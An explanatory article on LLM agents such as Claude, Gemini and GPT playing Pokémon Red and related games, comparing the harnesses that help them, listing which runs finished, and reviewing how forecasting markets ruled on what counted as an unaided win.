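# Will an LLM agent beat Pokémon Red without human-built help, and what would it show?

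## What does an LLM need in order to play Pokémon Red, and what counts as human-built help?

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game that Nintendo released for its Game Boy handheld in 1996. Since February 2025, it has also been an informal test of large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Anthropic began live-streaming Claude's attempts at the game on Twitch that month, and independent developers soon set up streams for other models, some of which have since finished the game. How much of that success is due to the model depends on the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which supplies the model's view of the game, tools, memory and instructions. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop inside such software, repeatedly observing and acting.

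### The game

The player steers a boy through a region of towns, roads and caves, catching creatures called Pokémon and training them to fight. TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models* describes the aim as winning eight badges from eight gym leaders and then defeating the Elite Four, a series of increasingly difficult trainers. After them, the player faces one last opponent, the Champion. An average human takes about 26 hours to finish the game.

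LLMs handle the turn-based battles reasonably well, but they have more trouble getting from one badge to the next. Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon, both early in the game, are mazes. The Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement, has floor tiles that send the player spinning in a fixed direction. In Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, the player has to push boulders onto switches. Several of these places are designed to mislead the player. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team with a long appendix on Pokémon, describes spots where the exit looks close but the player must first take a detour to reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly had trouble with these.

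Progress also depends on getting certain moves and items. Small trees block the road in places until the player has the move Cut. To use Cut, the player must finish an errand aboard a ship, catch a Pokémon that can learn the move, add it to the team and teach it. For Flash, another such move, the player must catch ten kinds of Pokémon and walk back to find the man who hands it over. The elevator in the Rocket Hideout needs a Lift Key, the doors of an eleven-storey office tower need a Card Key, and the seventh gym stays shut until the player has searched a three-floor mansion for a Secret Key. The Safari Zone, which holds two more required moves, charges 500 in game money for entry and allows 500 steps per visit. None of these requirements is hard to understand, but an agent has to remember why it wanted a key through hundreds of unrelated fights and wrong turns.

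Losing is a minor setback in Pokémon Red. If every Pokémon in the team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half of the money and wakes up at the nearest healing station, with badges and items intact. There is no game over, so an agent can fail repeatedly and lose mostly time. The Safari Zone comes closest to an exception, since repeated entry fees can leave a player without money. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Claude once let its whole team faint on purpose to get out of Mt. Moon. It then deleted its notes on the cave, having wrongly concluded that it had found the way through.

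*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game as hard for any artificial player because it involves several tasks at once, takes tens of thousands of steps, and requires exploration with little guidance. The paper's agent, which was not an LLM, learned by trial and error in the game itself and got as far as completing Cerulean City, home of the second gym.

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the Claude stream, helps the company's customers build agents and picked the game for its length. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude copes when it has to work "over a very long period of time", and he described the game to The Information as a way to watch Claude on a long-term solo project. Claude 3 Sonnet could not get the game going at all, and 3.5 Sonnet showed what Hershey called "glimmers of hope". He did not program a route for Claude to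 follow, because that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game either, although Claude had learned a good deal about it from text, such as the names and order of the gym leaders.

### One cycle of the loop

An LLM takes in text and images and outputs text. It can't press buttons itself, and it does nothing between calls. The harness therefore runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy, and repeats the same cycle, called a step, thousands of times.

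In Hershey's early-2025 version, the software assembled a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, Claude's own notes, a summary of earlier play and the recent history. The history ended with a screenshot and the RAM state, which was information such as location, money, badges and the team's health that the software read from the emulator's memory and passed on as text. Claude wrote some reasoning and ended with a tool call, which could be a list of buttons to press, a spot on the screen to walk to, or an edit to its notes. The software carried out the call, took a new screenshot and began again. Claude saw nothing between the two screenshots, so if the character walked into a tree halfway, Claude had to work that out from the next picture.

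After each step the software also checked the length of the history, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once. This limit, called the context window, was about 200,000 tokens for Claude. If each step added 1,000 tokens, an invented but modest figure, the window would fill after 200 steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to reach its third badge. So when the history passed a set length, Claude wrote a summary, and the software replaced the old messages with it. Summaries of summaries lose detail, so the agent also needs notes to preserve facts like "this ladder leads back to the entrance" through dozens of clearings.

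A larger context window helps less than one might expect. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in a million tokens, but the *Gemini 2.5* report notes, from anecdotal evidence, that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Notes can also mislead the agent. Once a false belief gets into the goals and summaries, the agent rereads it at every step, and the report describes Gemini chasing impossible goals for long stretches as a result. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account from April 2025 of running three models on a basic version of Hershey's harness, reports that the models often did not write down the solution to a puzzle that had taken them hours, because they had no sense of how long anything had taken.

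### The Claude and Gemini harnesses of 2025

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no affiliation to Google, started a rival stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a near-identical twin of Red. Julian Bradshaw compared the two set-ups that April in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, and Google's report later described the finished Gemini harness. Put together with what was visible of Claude's, they give this picture:

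| Part | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with coordinates and marks for walkable tiles | Screenshot with game data laid over part of it |
| RAM state | Location, money, badges, items, team | A selection of game facts, including the type of each tile |
| Map | Current screen only | Stored map of all explored tiles, with type, exits and visit counts |
| Movement | Navigator: code that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | Pathfinder: a second Gemini that plans routes over the map |
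| Memory | Summaries, plus a knowledge base that Claude edits | Summaries every 100 turns, compressed every 1,000, plus ranked goals |
| Critic | A second Claude that reviews the notes after a summary | A second Gemini that comments every 25 turns |
| Puzzle solver | None | A further Gemini with a prompt for boulder puzzles |

The two harnesses have much the same kinds of parts. Bradshaw judged that Gemini's text labels and text map gave it a significant advantage, since neither model could read the Game Boy's screen well. The *Gemini 2.5* report provides the strongest evidence for this. Zhang removed the pictures for part of the game, and Gemini played roughly as well without them, in effect playing a text game supplied by the harness.

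It is less clear which model had the better movement tool. Bradshaw thought Claude's navigator was arguably better because it reliably moves the character to any valid spot. A commenter under the post disagreed, and seems to be right about large mazes. The navigator could only reach spots on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall, while Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across an explored map. Google's report mentions paths of up to 50 actions, and 150 in the extreme case.

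The pathfinder, though, was Gemini itself reasoning through the route, without any route-finding code. According to the stream's description, it simulated breadth-first search, which checks every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on. According to Google's report, the prompt didn't specify an algorithm. Zhang may have changed the prompt between the two accounts. Either way, the tool's performance depended on the model, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed even on simpler paths.

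Zhang also kept adding help while Gemini played. He added the pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini used it to get through a spinning-tile maze in the Rocket Hideout where it had been stuck. He added the boulder solver in Victory Road, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles alone and was making slow progress on the rest. He also told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain gang member twice to get the Lift Key, a quirk the game's makers fixed in a later edition.

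Zhang wrote on his Twitch page, which Bradshaw reproduces, that this was not cheating because he was improving Gemini's general decision-making, he gave no walkthroughs, and Claude's harness had gone through similar refinement before its stream began. His reply is fair but incomplete. A developer who watches an agent get stuck and then supplies the missing part is putting knowledge of the game into the harness, even if no line of it contains a solution. Zhang froze the harness for a second run in May, so he made no repairs during that run, but the harness still contained the parts he had chosen with hindsight. He never claimed otherwise, and he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. When someone asked why Gemini had got further than Claude, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, a later LessWrong post, prefers the Claude stream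 as a measure of progress because the other projects' harnesses help their models significantly more.

The value of each part is clearest when it is removed. *Research Notes* ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic code, adding the missing parts back as needed. Without coloured marks for walkable and blocked tiles, the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls. Without a line of text naming the current town, they made up a location and acted on it. Even with that line, some treated it as wrong until the prompt included a stern instruction to trust it. All three usually began the game by heading for a bed or a potted plant, mistaking it for the staircase, and took 50 to 70 actions to leave the room. The critic model did more good than harm, though it occasionally picked up a false belief from the main conversation and reinforced it.

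### A scale of help

At the top of the scale, the model hardly matters. PokeBotBad, a hand-written speedrunning program with no language model, finished the game in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017. A harness with a walkthrough and solvers for the hard puzzles is closer to that end, because it leaves the model fewer decisions about what to do. Zhang's boulder tool and Lift Key hint are help of this kind, though they covered only a small part of the game.

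Maps and pathfinding are the next level down. The model still chooses its own goals, but it doesn't have to remember where things are or how to reach them. Access to RAM state helps less. The model plans its own routes but doesn't have to work out from the pixels which town it is in or how much health its team has left. A vision-only harness gives the least help, since it shows the model only screenshots and its own notes and accepts only button presses. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a Claude model had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, this way. By comparison, *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that the best models had completed 0.48% of the games on VideoGameBench, the closest academic test under such conditions.

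Real harnesses do not always fit on one level. A critic model is a general tool, for example, but its prompt may list mistakes that people have seen agents make in Pokémon Red. A line of advice can matter as much as a tool. In *Research Notes*, Claude explored Viridian Forest noticeably better once the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying the next. *Research Notes* treats help as fair if it makes up for things the models are not built for, such as long-term memory and good eyesight, and leaves most of the reasoning to them. Bradshaw was stricter, holding that Pokémon would be a good benchmark only when LLMs could mostly manage without specialised tools.

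Even the bottom level needs some harness. A program has to run the emulator, capture the screen, turn the model's text into button presses and call the model again. Because the game is long, something also has to deal with the context window when it fills up, and a person has to tell the model to play. "Unaided" can therefore only sensibly mean without parts built for this game. A rough test is whether the same harness could run a different game unchanged. Screen capture, buttons, a notes file and a summariser would pass, while the tile map and the boulder solver would fail. Strictly, the RAM reader would fail too, since its author had to find out where Red stores its badges. The RAM reader is the contentious case, and forecasters who bet on these runs had to take a position on it.

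What the model remembers about Pokémon from its training falls outside this definition, because it is part of the model and not the harness. That knowledge can mislead the model as well as help it. Gemini spent many hours looking for a Tea item that a thirsty guard demands in the remakes, but the item does not exist in the original game. For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer. A harness can also make the game harder. Zhang's sent button presses with a delay, which created a trap that ordinary players never meet, on a sloping road that pushes the player south. Gemini was stuck there for four hours before it flew to another town.

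### Jev

In September 2026, a model that was not an LLM finished Pokémon Red. Christian Mathiesen, of the software company Frigade, had connected the game to Jev, a decision model that receives a list of options, assigns odds to each and picks one. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that the run took under a week and that Claude Opus 5, an LLM, coached Jev when it got stuck. The run reportedly took 16,150 decisions and cost $1.65.

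Jev needed fewer than half as many decisions for the whole game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed actions for three badges. Each decision cost about a hundredth of a cent, roughly 150 times less than a step in *Research Notes*, where 2,000 steps cost about $30. But a decision and a step are very different units. Claude began each step with a screenshot and had to work out what to do next. Before Jev was called, other software had already worked out the situation and picked the few moves worth considering, which is a good share of playing Pokémon. Mathiesen acknowledges this on the project's page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, which also advertises Frigade's product guides: "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide." When Jev had to choose the buttons itself, it reportedly never got out of the first town.

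## Which models have finished the game, and with how much help?

Several LLMs have finished Pokémon Red or a closely related game. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first, in May 2025, with a map, a pathfinder and a boulder solver. Later models needed less help, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported a win in a remake of the game from screenshots alone.

| Model | Game | Date | Help | Time or count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
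| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | From February 2025 | RAM state, navigator, notes | Over 200,000 actions | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | March to May 2025 | Heavy, growing during the run | 813 hours | Finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | From May 2025 | Heavy, fixed | 406.5 hours | Finished |
| o3 | Red | 2025 | More than Claude's | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | More than Claude's | 6,470 steps | Finished |
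| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | From November 2025 | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet's | About 230,000 steps | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Early 2026 | Similar | About 30,000 steps to Victory Road | Stuck there |
| Gemini | Blue | About March 2026 | Light, but could write code | Unclear | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Light, with new image tools | Disputed | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | June 2026 | Vision-only | About 50 hours | Finished |
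| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | 2026 | Vision-only | Unclear | Finished |

### The first completions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got past its third badge, even after more than 200,000 actions in the public run. To progress from there, the player has to go back to Cerulean City and cut down a small tree to leave by the east side. Gemini had learned about this exit from its training data, and some followers of the streams think that is why it got so much further. Later Claude models had learned about it too.

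Gemini's first run ended on 2 May 2025. It took 813 hours according to *Gemini 2.5*, and about 106,500 actions by a viewer's count. The second run began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours and 36,801 actions. Some later papers quote only the second run's 406 hours. The second run took half as long as the first but used only about a third as many actions, because its average action took 40 seconds rather than 27.

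It is hard to say what made the second run faster, because Google had released a newer version of the model and Zhang had finished the harness. During the first run he had also rewritten the prompt many times, even adding a reminder to use Surf, the move for crossing water, when a long route crossed water. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his description of the stream, Zhang says that in the second run he would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini permanently stuck, and that he would then fix the harness and start over.

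Gemini still made time-consuming mistakes. In the second run, it needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After losing, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back. When Zhang left the stream running after the first win, Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, apparently because the map no longer had any unexplored areas to draw it in the right direction.

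On another stream, GPT_Plays_Pokemon, OpenAI's o3 finished Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 later finished it in 6,470, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. These steps are cycles of the agent loop, though the article treats them as steps that the game's hero walked. The headline's ranking of GPT-5 far ahead of Claude and Gemini means little because the harnesses gave the models different amounts of help.

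*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026), which sets up a standard Pokémon benchmark, concludes that the early runs cannot be meaningfully compared because they used different games, harnesses and scoring methods. A fair comparison would run every model through a whole game in the same harness. As of late 2025 nobody had done this, partly because of the high cost and because each of the three main streamers had free access to only one company's models.

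### Gemini with fewer tools

After people criticised his elaborate harness, Zhang began to remove parts of it. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2025, Gemini had general tools instead of the ready-made pathfinder and boulder solver: one for defining its own helper agents, one for running code, and a notepad. With these it beat a hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, in August 2025, and Pokémon Crystal, the sequel, in November.

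Gemini used the general tools to build specific ones. It found a loophole in the button-pressing tool and used it to build a routine for sending longer sequences. In Crystal, it worked through a puzzle with several switches by writing a table of their combinations in its notepad. It rewrote its battle and navigation helpers throughout the Yellow Legacy run, so the harness kept changing. Gemini was now doing some of the work that Zhang had done by hand in the spring.

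Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's. The record of this win is thin, mainly notes on the Twitch stream. According to these notes, Zhang had dropped the map, the prepared pathfinding and boulder agents, and the data on which tiles are walkable. Gemini could still write Python scripts to plan its routes. Claude's harness marked walkable tiles on the screen, so neither model had strictly less help. Unlike the tile marks, a tool for running code would work unchanged in a different game.

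This win came roughly two months before Claude's, so Claude was not the first LLM to finish the game with a fairly light harness, although Claude's progress is much better documented.

### Where Opus 4.5 and 4.6 got stuck

Claude Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office tower with locked doors, after about 29,000 steps and spent just over 50,000 more inside. The Card Key that opens them lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them anyway, even though the harness added a small text label. When it did notice the key, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the key on one trip for no apparent reason.

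The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, took only about 8,000 steps. Opus 4.5 explored it systematically and kept good notes. It came out with Surf but without the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Much later it realised what was missing and used its notes to get back to the right place quickly.

Opus 4.5 did far worse in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, which took it 112,000 steps over several months. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and it could not work out which switch did what. It also wrote mistakes into its notes and then relied on them. It eventually found the Secret Key, which viewers put down to luck. It reached Victory Road and was still stuck there at about 230,000 steps. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6, and the stream started again from the beginning.

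Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, which was a huge improvement. It then got stuck for months on the cave's boulder-and-switch puzzles. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for that, and it began to treat the switch's existence as uncertain.

Followers of the stream disagree about why. One explanation is that the model could not see the switch. A viewer who watched closely objected that Opus 4.6 often noticed an odd-looking tile, guessed that it was an item or "floor decoration", and moved on. At one point it recorded what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but it later deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, this was at least as much a failure of reasoning and memory as of vision, since a player looking for a place to put a boulder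 should try the one tile that looks different.

When Claude models were confused, they tended to use Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. In Victory Road, this reset the puzzles and wiped out their progress.

### Opus 4.7 finishes Red

Claude Opus 4.7 beat the Champion in May 2026, a little over a year after the stream began. Hershey had changed the harness again for this run, adding some help and removing some.

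Hershey added tools that let Claude zoom in on part of the screen and save all or part of a screenshot for later. Claude could also send longer sequences of buttons in one step, including repeated presses of the A button in menus and conversations. Running from the random fights in Victory Road therefore used less of the context window, which those fights would otherwise have filled. But recent versions of the harness no longer had the critic model, some of the hints for interpreting the picture, or much of the general advice in the prompt. Hershey had also lifted limits on Claude's notes and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes.

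The zoom tool probably did not determine the run's outcome, since Opus 4.7 could see the troublesome switches without it. Zooming did help with the floor arrows in the Rocket Hideout, but one viewer thought the repeated button presses mattered more. The saved screenshots were occasionally useful. For example, Claude walked past the healing station in Cerulean City, mistaking it for a shop, then used an earlier picture to correct itself.

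The model had also improved. It could avoid the line of sight of trainers, who start a fight when they spot the player. It also gave up sooner on things that were not working, though this did not always help. When Claude had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, the move that lights caves, even though the harness already marked the walkable tiles. It also abandoned puzzles it could have solved by staying, and spent many steps walking between them.

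Claude was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig when it found the move, and that it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. It still had to solve some boulder puzzles repeatedly, but its notes were good enough to do this efficiently. In one puzzle, it took nearly a day to try pushing a boulder further left, even though its notes and screenshots showed a switch there. Claude needed a couple of attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After a narrow loss to the Champion, it remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

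The number of steps in the whole run is uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gives about 112,000 steps "over multiple months of play" in an August 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence. The same figure has been reported for Opus 4.5's time in the mansion, and the duration also fits that episode. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.6 started only in early 2026 and was stuck for months before Opus 4.7 took over. Viewers also say Opus 4.7 saved a huge number of steps compared with earlier runs. A mix-up is the most likely explanation, so the figure needs a second source before it can be used for the whole run.

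Even a correct step count would be hard to interpret. If Claude sends ten button presses per step instead of three, the count falls even if it plays no better. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the new harness, which would show how much the harness changes helped. The finish is stronger evidence than any of the counts, since Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road and did not get out.

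### What happens without a harness?

Two months before Claude's win, Karten and colleagues reported that the best models made almost no progress in Pokémon without a sophisticated harness. Their test used Pokémon Emerald, a later game set in a different region, and covered only the route to the first gym leader, divided into 15 milestones. Models without a harness completed effectively 0% of this route. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations.

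General programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, were not enough either. Their agents lost track of where they were in the game and made false assumptions about what they had already done. With the paper's own harness, which includes a pathfinder and separate agents for battles and gym puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash beat the gym leader in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours, and an average human took 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the models generated their responses, which penalised slow models.

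These results conflict less with the streams than they seem to. "Without a harness" meant raw calls to a model, with no system for memory or planning, whereas even a vision-only harness lets the model keep notes. *Continual Harness*, a May paper with the same first author, shows that a model may need little more than raw calls. In its most basic set-up, Karten and colleagues gave Gemini screenshots, a text map of the tiles on the screen, buttons and a general prompt, but no stored notes or helper agents. The Pro version of Gemini 3 reached 98% of 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, at a median cost of $215. The smaller Flash reached 77%, and the smallest, Flash-Lite, reached 20%.

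The text map came from the game's internal data, so this was not a vision-only run, and reaching the milestones is not the same as finishing the game. Still, a strong model reached nearly all of them without a pathfinder or walkthrough. When the harness also let the models rewrite their own prompts, notes and tools during play, Pro reached 100% for $130. Flash-Lite fell to between 3% and 13%, so letting a model build its own tools apparently helps only if it is good enough to build useful ones.

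### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced that it had played FireRed from start to finish "using only raw game screenshots". The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Anthropic said earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness.

FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red for the Game Boy Advance. It has the same region and largely the same plot, so a player needs the same kinds of planning. But the picture is easier to read, because the screen is larger (240 by 160 pixels instead of 160 by 144) and the graphics are more detailed. Healing stations have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In Red, every Claude model at first confused the two in Cerulean City because it applied the colours of the later games, which are correct in FireRed. Since misreading the screen had held back earlier models so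 much, a model that beats FireRed would not necessarily beat Red.

Anthropic published a time-lapse of less than a minute. It did not publish the number of steps or attempts, the cost, the prompt or the harness code, so outsiders cannot check how much help the model had. Planned Obsolescence puts the run at about 50 hours of gameplay, which Cotra considers not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need. She treats the 50 hours as real time, but the run took longer if the figure comes from the game's own clock and the game paused while Claude was thinking.

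Like Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The public could watch the run on the GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream.

### The original game from screenshots

No vision-only completion of the original Red or Blue appears to be documented as of early December 2026. The two FireRed wins suggest that current models may be able to do it, and someone may have already done it without attracting attention.

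The closest published test, *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), goes only as far as the first badge. It had models play Pokémon Blue as fast as they could, all using OpenCode, an open-source harness for programming. In the live part of the test, a model looked at the current screenshot and chose the next button or short sequence of buttons. The score was the number of frames, which the Game Boy draws at about 60 a second.

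Claude Opus 5 reached the badge in 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, got stuck near the start of the game, around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia.

Opus 5 was thus about four times slower than the record, which belongs to a specialist who has practised the route. In the Emerald test, the average human was between four and five times slower than the best one. If the ratio is similar in Blue, Opus 5 played the opening at roughly the pace of an ordinary person. Three models got this far in a general programming harness. In March, agents in such harnesses had struggled on the way to Emerald's first gym. The games, models and rules differ, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

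The models were much worse at improving a finished run. Fujinuma and colleagues gave them the full list of button presses from Opus 5's attempt and 200 rounds to edit it. After each round, a model got feedback on whether its version still reached the badge and how quickly. No model cut the number of frames by more than 1%.

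## How did Manifold and other forecasters decide what counts as an unaided win?

Forecasters rarely required an unaided win. Most used the help Claude already had as their baseline and argued about how much more help a winner could have. Much of the betting took place on Manifold, a website where users trade shares in the answers to questions with play money called mana. A price of 40% means traders put the probability at about 40%. Whoever creates a question writes its rules and judges the outcome.

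### The "Pokèmon Master" market

Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025), created by a user called Sketchy, has the most detailed rules. An LLM had to win every gym badge in one of the main Pokémon games and then beat the Elite Four and the final rival. Sketchy ruled out models with special training on Pokémon or other video games, and runs in which the developer gave hints about an obstacle during play. Sketchy allowed notes, custom prompts and unlimited attempts. Developers could also make general improvements during a run, as long as the model could then have played the whole game without further improvements.

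The remaining condition allowed only "minimal non-LLM programmatic assistance", meaning little help from ordinary code. Claude's navigator, which walks to a chosen spot on the screen, already seemed "a little bit cheating" to Sketchy, who thought a run with help roughly twice as bad might not count. Nobody can measure "twice as bad", so the condition left a lot to judgement.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Blue on 2 May 2025, Julian Bradshaw told Sketchy that the win should not count because Zhang had changed the harness too much during the run. Bradshaw's main example was the boulder solver, the extra Gemini that Zhang had added in Victory Road. Sketchy agreed that this was "significantly over the boundary" for such changes.

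Zhang's second run had the boulder solver from the start. On 4 June, while Gemini was still playing, Sketchy announced that this run would count if Gemini finished it without further help, but called it "on the edge". Zhang had made two small repairs to the harness during the run. One made the navigator wait for characters in the way instead of bumping into them. The other stopped the harness from treating cut-down trees as obstacles when the player had put the move Cut in storage. Bradshaw reported both to Sketchy, who allowed them.

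Gemini then finished the game. One trader, who had bet because of the 4 June announcement, wrote that there was "no room for second thoughts after the fact". After confirming that Zhang had made no more changes, Sketchy resolved the market YES on 10 June.

### Were the two rulings consistent?

Sketchy's test for help during a run was whether the model could play the whole game without further changes, and the second run tested that. Sketchy had never banned prompts or tools made for Pokémon, and though he or she considered the boulder solver "the worst part" of the harness, an LLM was still making the decisions. Sketchy would have judged a solver written in ordinary code differently. Bradshaw added that the market's description referred to Anthropic's Pokémon results, which Claude had achieved with a similar harness that included facts from the game's memory.

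Bradshaw had set a stricter standard for a good benchmark in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. A run can satisfy a market's rules and still be a poor test of the model.

The case against the second ruling is that Zhang built the solver with hindsight, and restarting the game turned it from a forbidden hint into legitimate preparation. Under this rule, a developer can get almost any prompt accepted by restarting. A trader called jack pointed out that the solver's prompt contained quite specific instructions on how to reason about the gates and switches in Victory Road. Sketchy's distinction between LLMs and ordinary code doesn't help much here, because a prompt can give away more of a puzzle than code does.

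The map is harder to defend than the boulder solver because it was ordinary code. It also worked out which explored tiles the player could currently reach. A viewer known as MrCheeze objected on Discord that the map gave "more like 100x" as much help as Claude's navigator, far above the limit of twice as much. MrCheeze gave the example of the Safari Zone, which limits the player's steps, and argued that no model of the time could move efficiently enough to get through it without a map.

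Bradshaw replied that the map was a kind of notes file, which the rules allowed, because it only filled in as Gemini explored. That seems generous, since a map that code draws from the game's memory rarely has the errors that can appear in notes a model writes itself. Claude Opus 4.5 later lost months in the Cinnabar mansion partly because its own notes were wrong.

MrCheeze's example has held up less well, because Opus 4.5 has since got through the Safari Zone with only its own notes. But Opus 4.5 is a much later model, and MrCheeze may well have been right about the models of spring 2025.

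Sketchy therefore applied the rule on mid-run help consistently, but interpreted "minimal" very loosely. If the rules had banned parts built for this game, neither run would have counted. Sketchy admitted that some people would consider the map too much help, and thought that "Goodharting" had already made Pokémon useless for comparing models. The term refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it.

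Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a much busier market with 111 traders, included a bet on whether another model would beat the Champion under criteria like Sketchy's. That bet also resolved YES.

### Did a win on Blue count as a win on Red?

Sketchy accepted any main Pokémon game. Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* covered only Red but allowed much more help. Developers could give the model any tools they liked, as long as no human assisted it after the initial set-up.

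A trader complained that even Claude had too much help. The harness constantly showed Claude information that human players have to remember, and Claude also had a pathfinding tool and 25 years of walkthroughs in its training data. Another trader imagined an extreme case, a program that reads the game's random seed and looks up a complete list of button presses for it. The rules would exclude that program because it would not be an LLM, but they set no limit on how much of the work the software around an LLM could do.

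The market's probability was 44% on 1 March 2025, with five traders, and 41% on 16 April, with ten. It hadn't risen even though Gemini had by then passed the point where Claude was stuck, perhaps because Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue rather than Red.

Commenters congratulated Gemini when it beat Blue in May, but the market did not pay out. The creator resolved it YES on 12 June, around the time a trader reported that OpenAI's o3 had beaten Red. It seems that Blue did not count, although the creator never said so. Zhang's changes during Gemini's first run would have been enough to reject it under the rule on human assistance. Gemini's second win came only a few days before the market resolved, so the timing does not show whether Blue counted. The o3 win satisfied the market's wording either way.

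### How good were the forecasts?

Traders in Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* (2025), a market on both Red and Blue, estimated the chance of a win by each of several dates. On 19 April they put the chance of a win by 8 May at 4%. Gemini finished its first run on 2 May.

Some of that 4% may have reflected doubts about the rules. The creator would disqualify a run if a human pressed the buttons or told the model to take a specific action, and traders were arguing about Zhang's Lift Key hint. The creator called the hint "a really fine line" because the bug that prompted it could have stopped an unsuspecting human too. How the creator finally ruled is unclear. But even if only the second run counted, the traders did badly, because they had given only a 7% chance to a win by 15 June.

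Only 16 people had traded on this market, and nobody seems to have corrected its inconsistent prices. Traders gave 34% to a win by 8 September and 54% to a win by 15 September. These prices imply a 20% chance of a win in one ordinary week, slightly more than in the entire period up to 23 August.

Forecasts for Claude, by contrast, were too early. Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of betting. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) shows five forecasters with a median date of 13 July 2025. They gave a 4.9% chance to a date after the end of 2025, but Claude won in May 2026. By October 2025 there were eight forecasters, and the Metaculus estimate had moved past the end of the year.

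Forecasters in 2025 expected Gemini's win too late and Claude's too early. The harnesses probably explain much of this. To predict when Gemini would finish, traders had to guess how many tools Zhang would add whenever Gemini got stuck, which depended on him as much as on the model. Hershey gave Claude much less help, and its progress depended more on improvements in the next model.

Forecasters did better in 2026. Since February, the Metaculus community had mostly expected a win in May or June, according to comments under *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*. The forecast had become easier because a Claude model had already reached Victory Road and few obstacles remained. One commenter took part of the blame for the poor 2025 forecast, having regularly given the other forecasters progress reports and personal impressions. One keen viewer can shift the estimate of a group of five to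 eight people.

Several traders also misjudged which part of the game would be hardest for Claude. In 2025 they worried about the Safari Zone, which one Manifold trader called "a massive problem", but Claude later spent far longer in the Cinnabar mansion and Victory Road.

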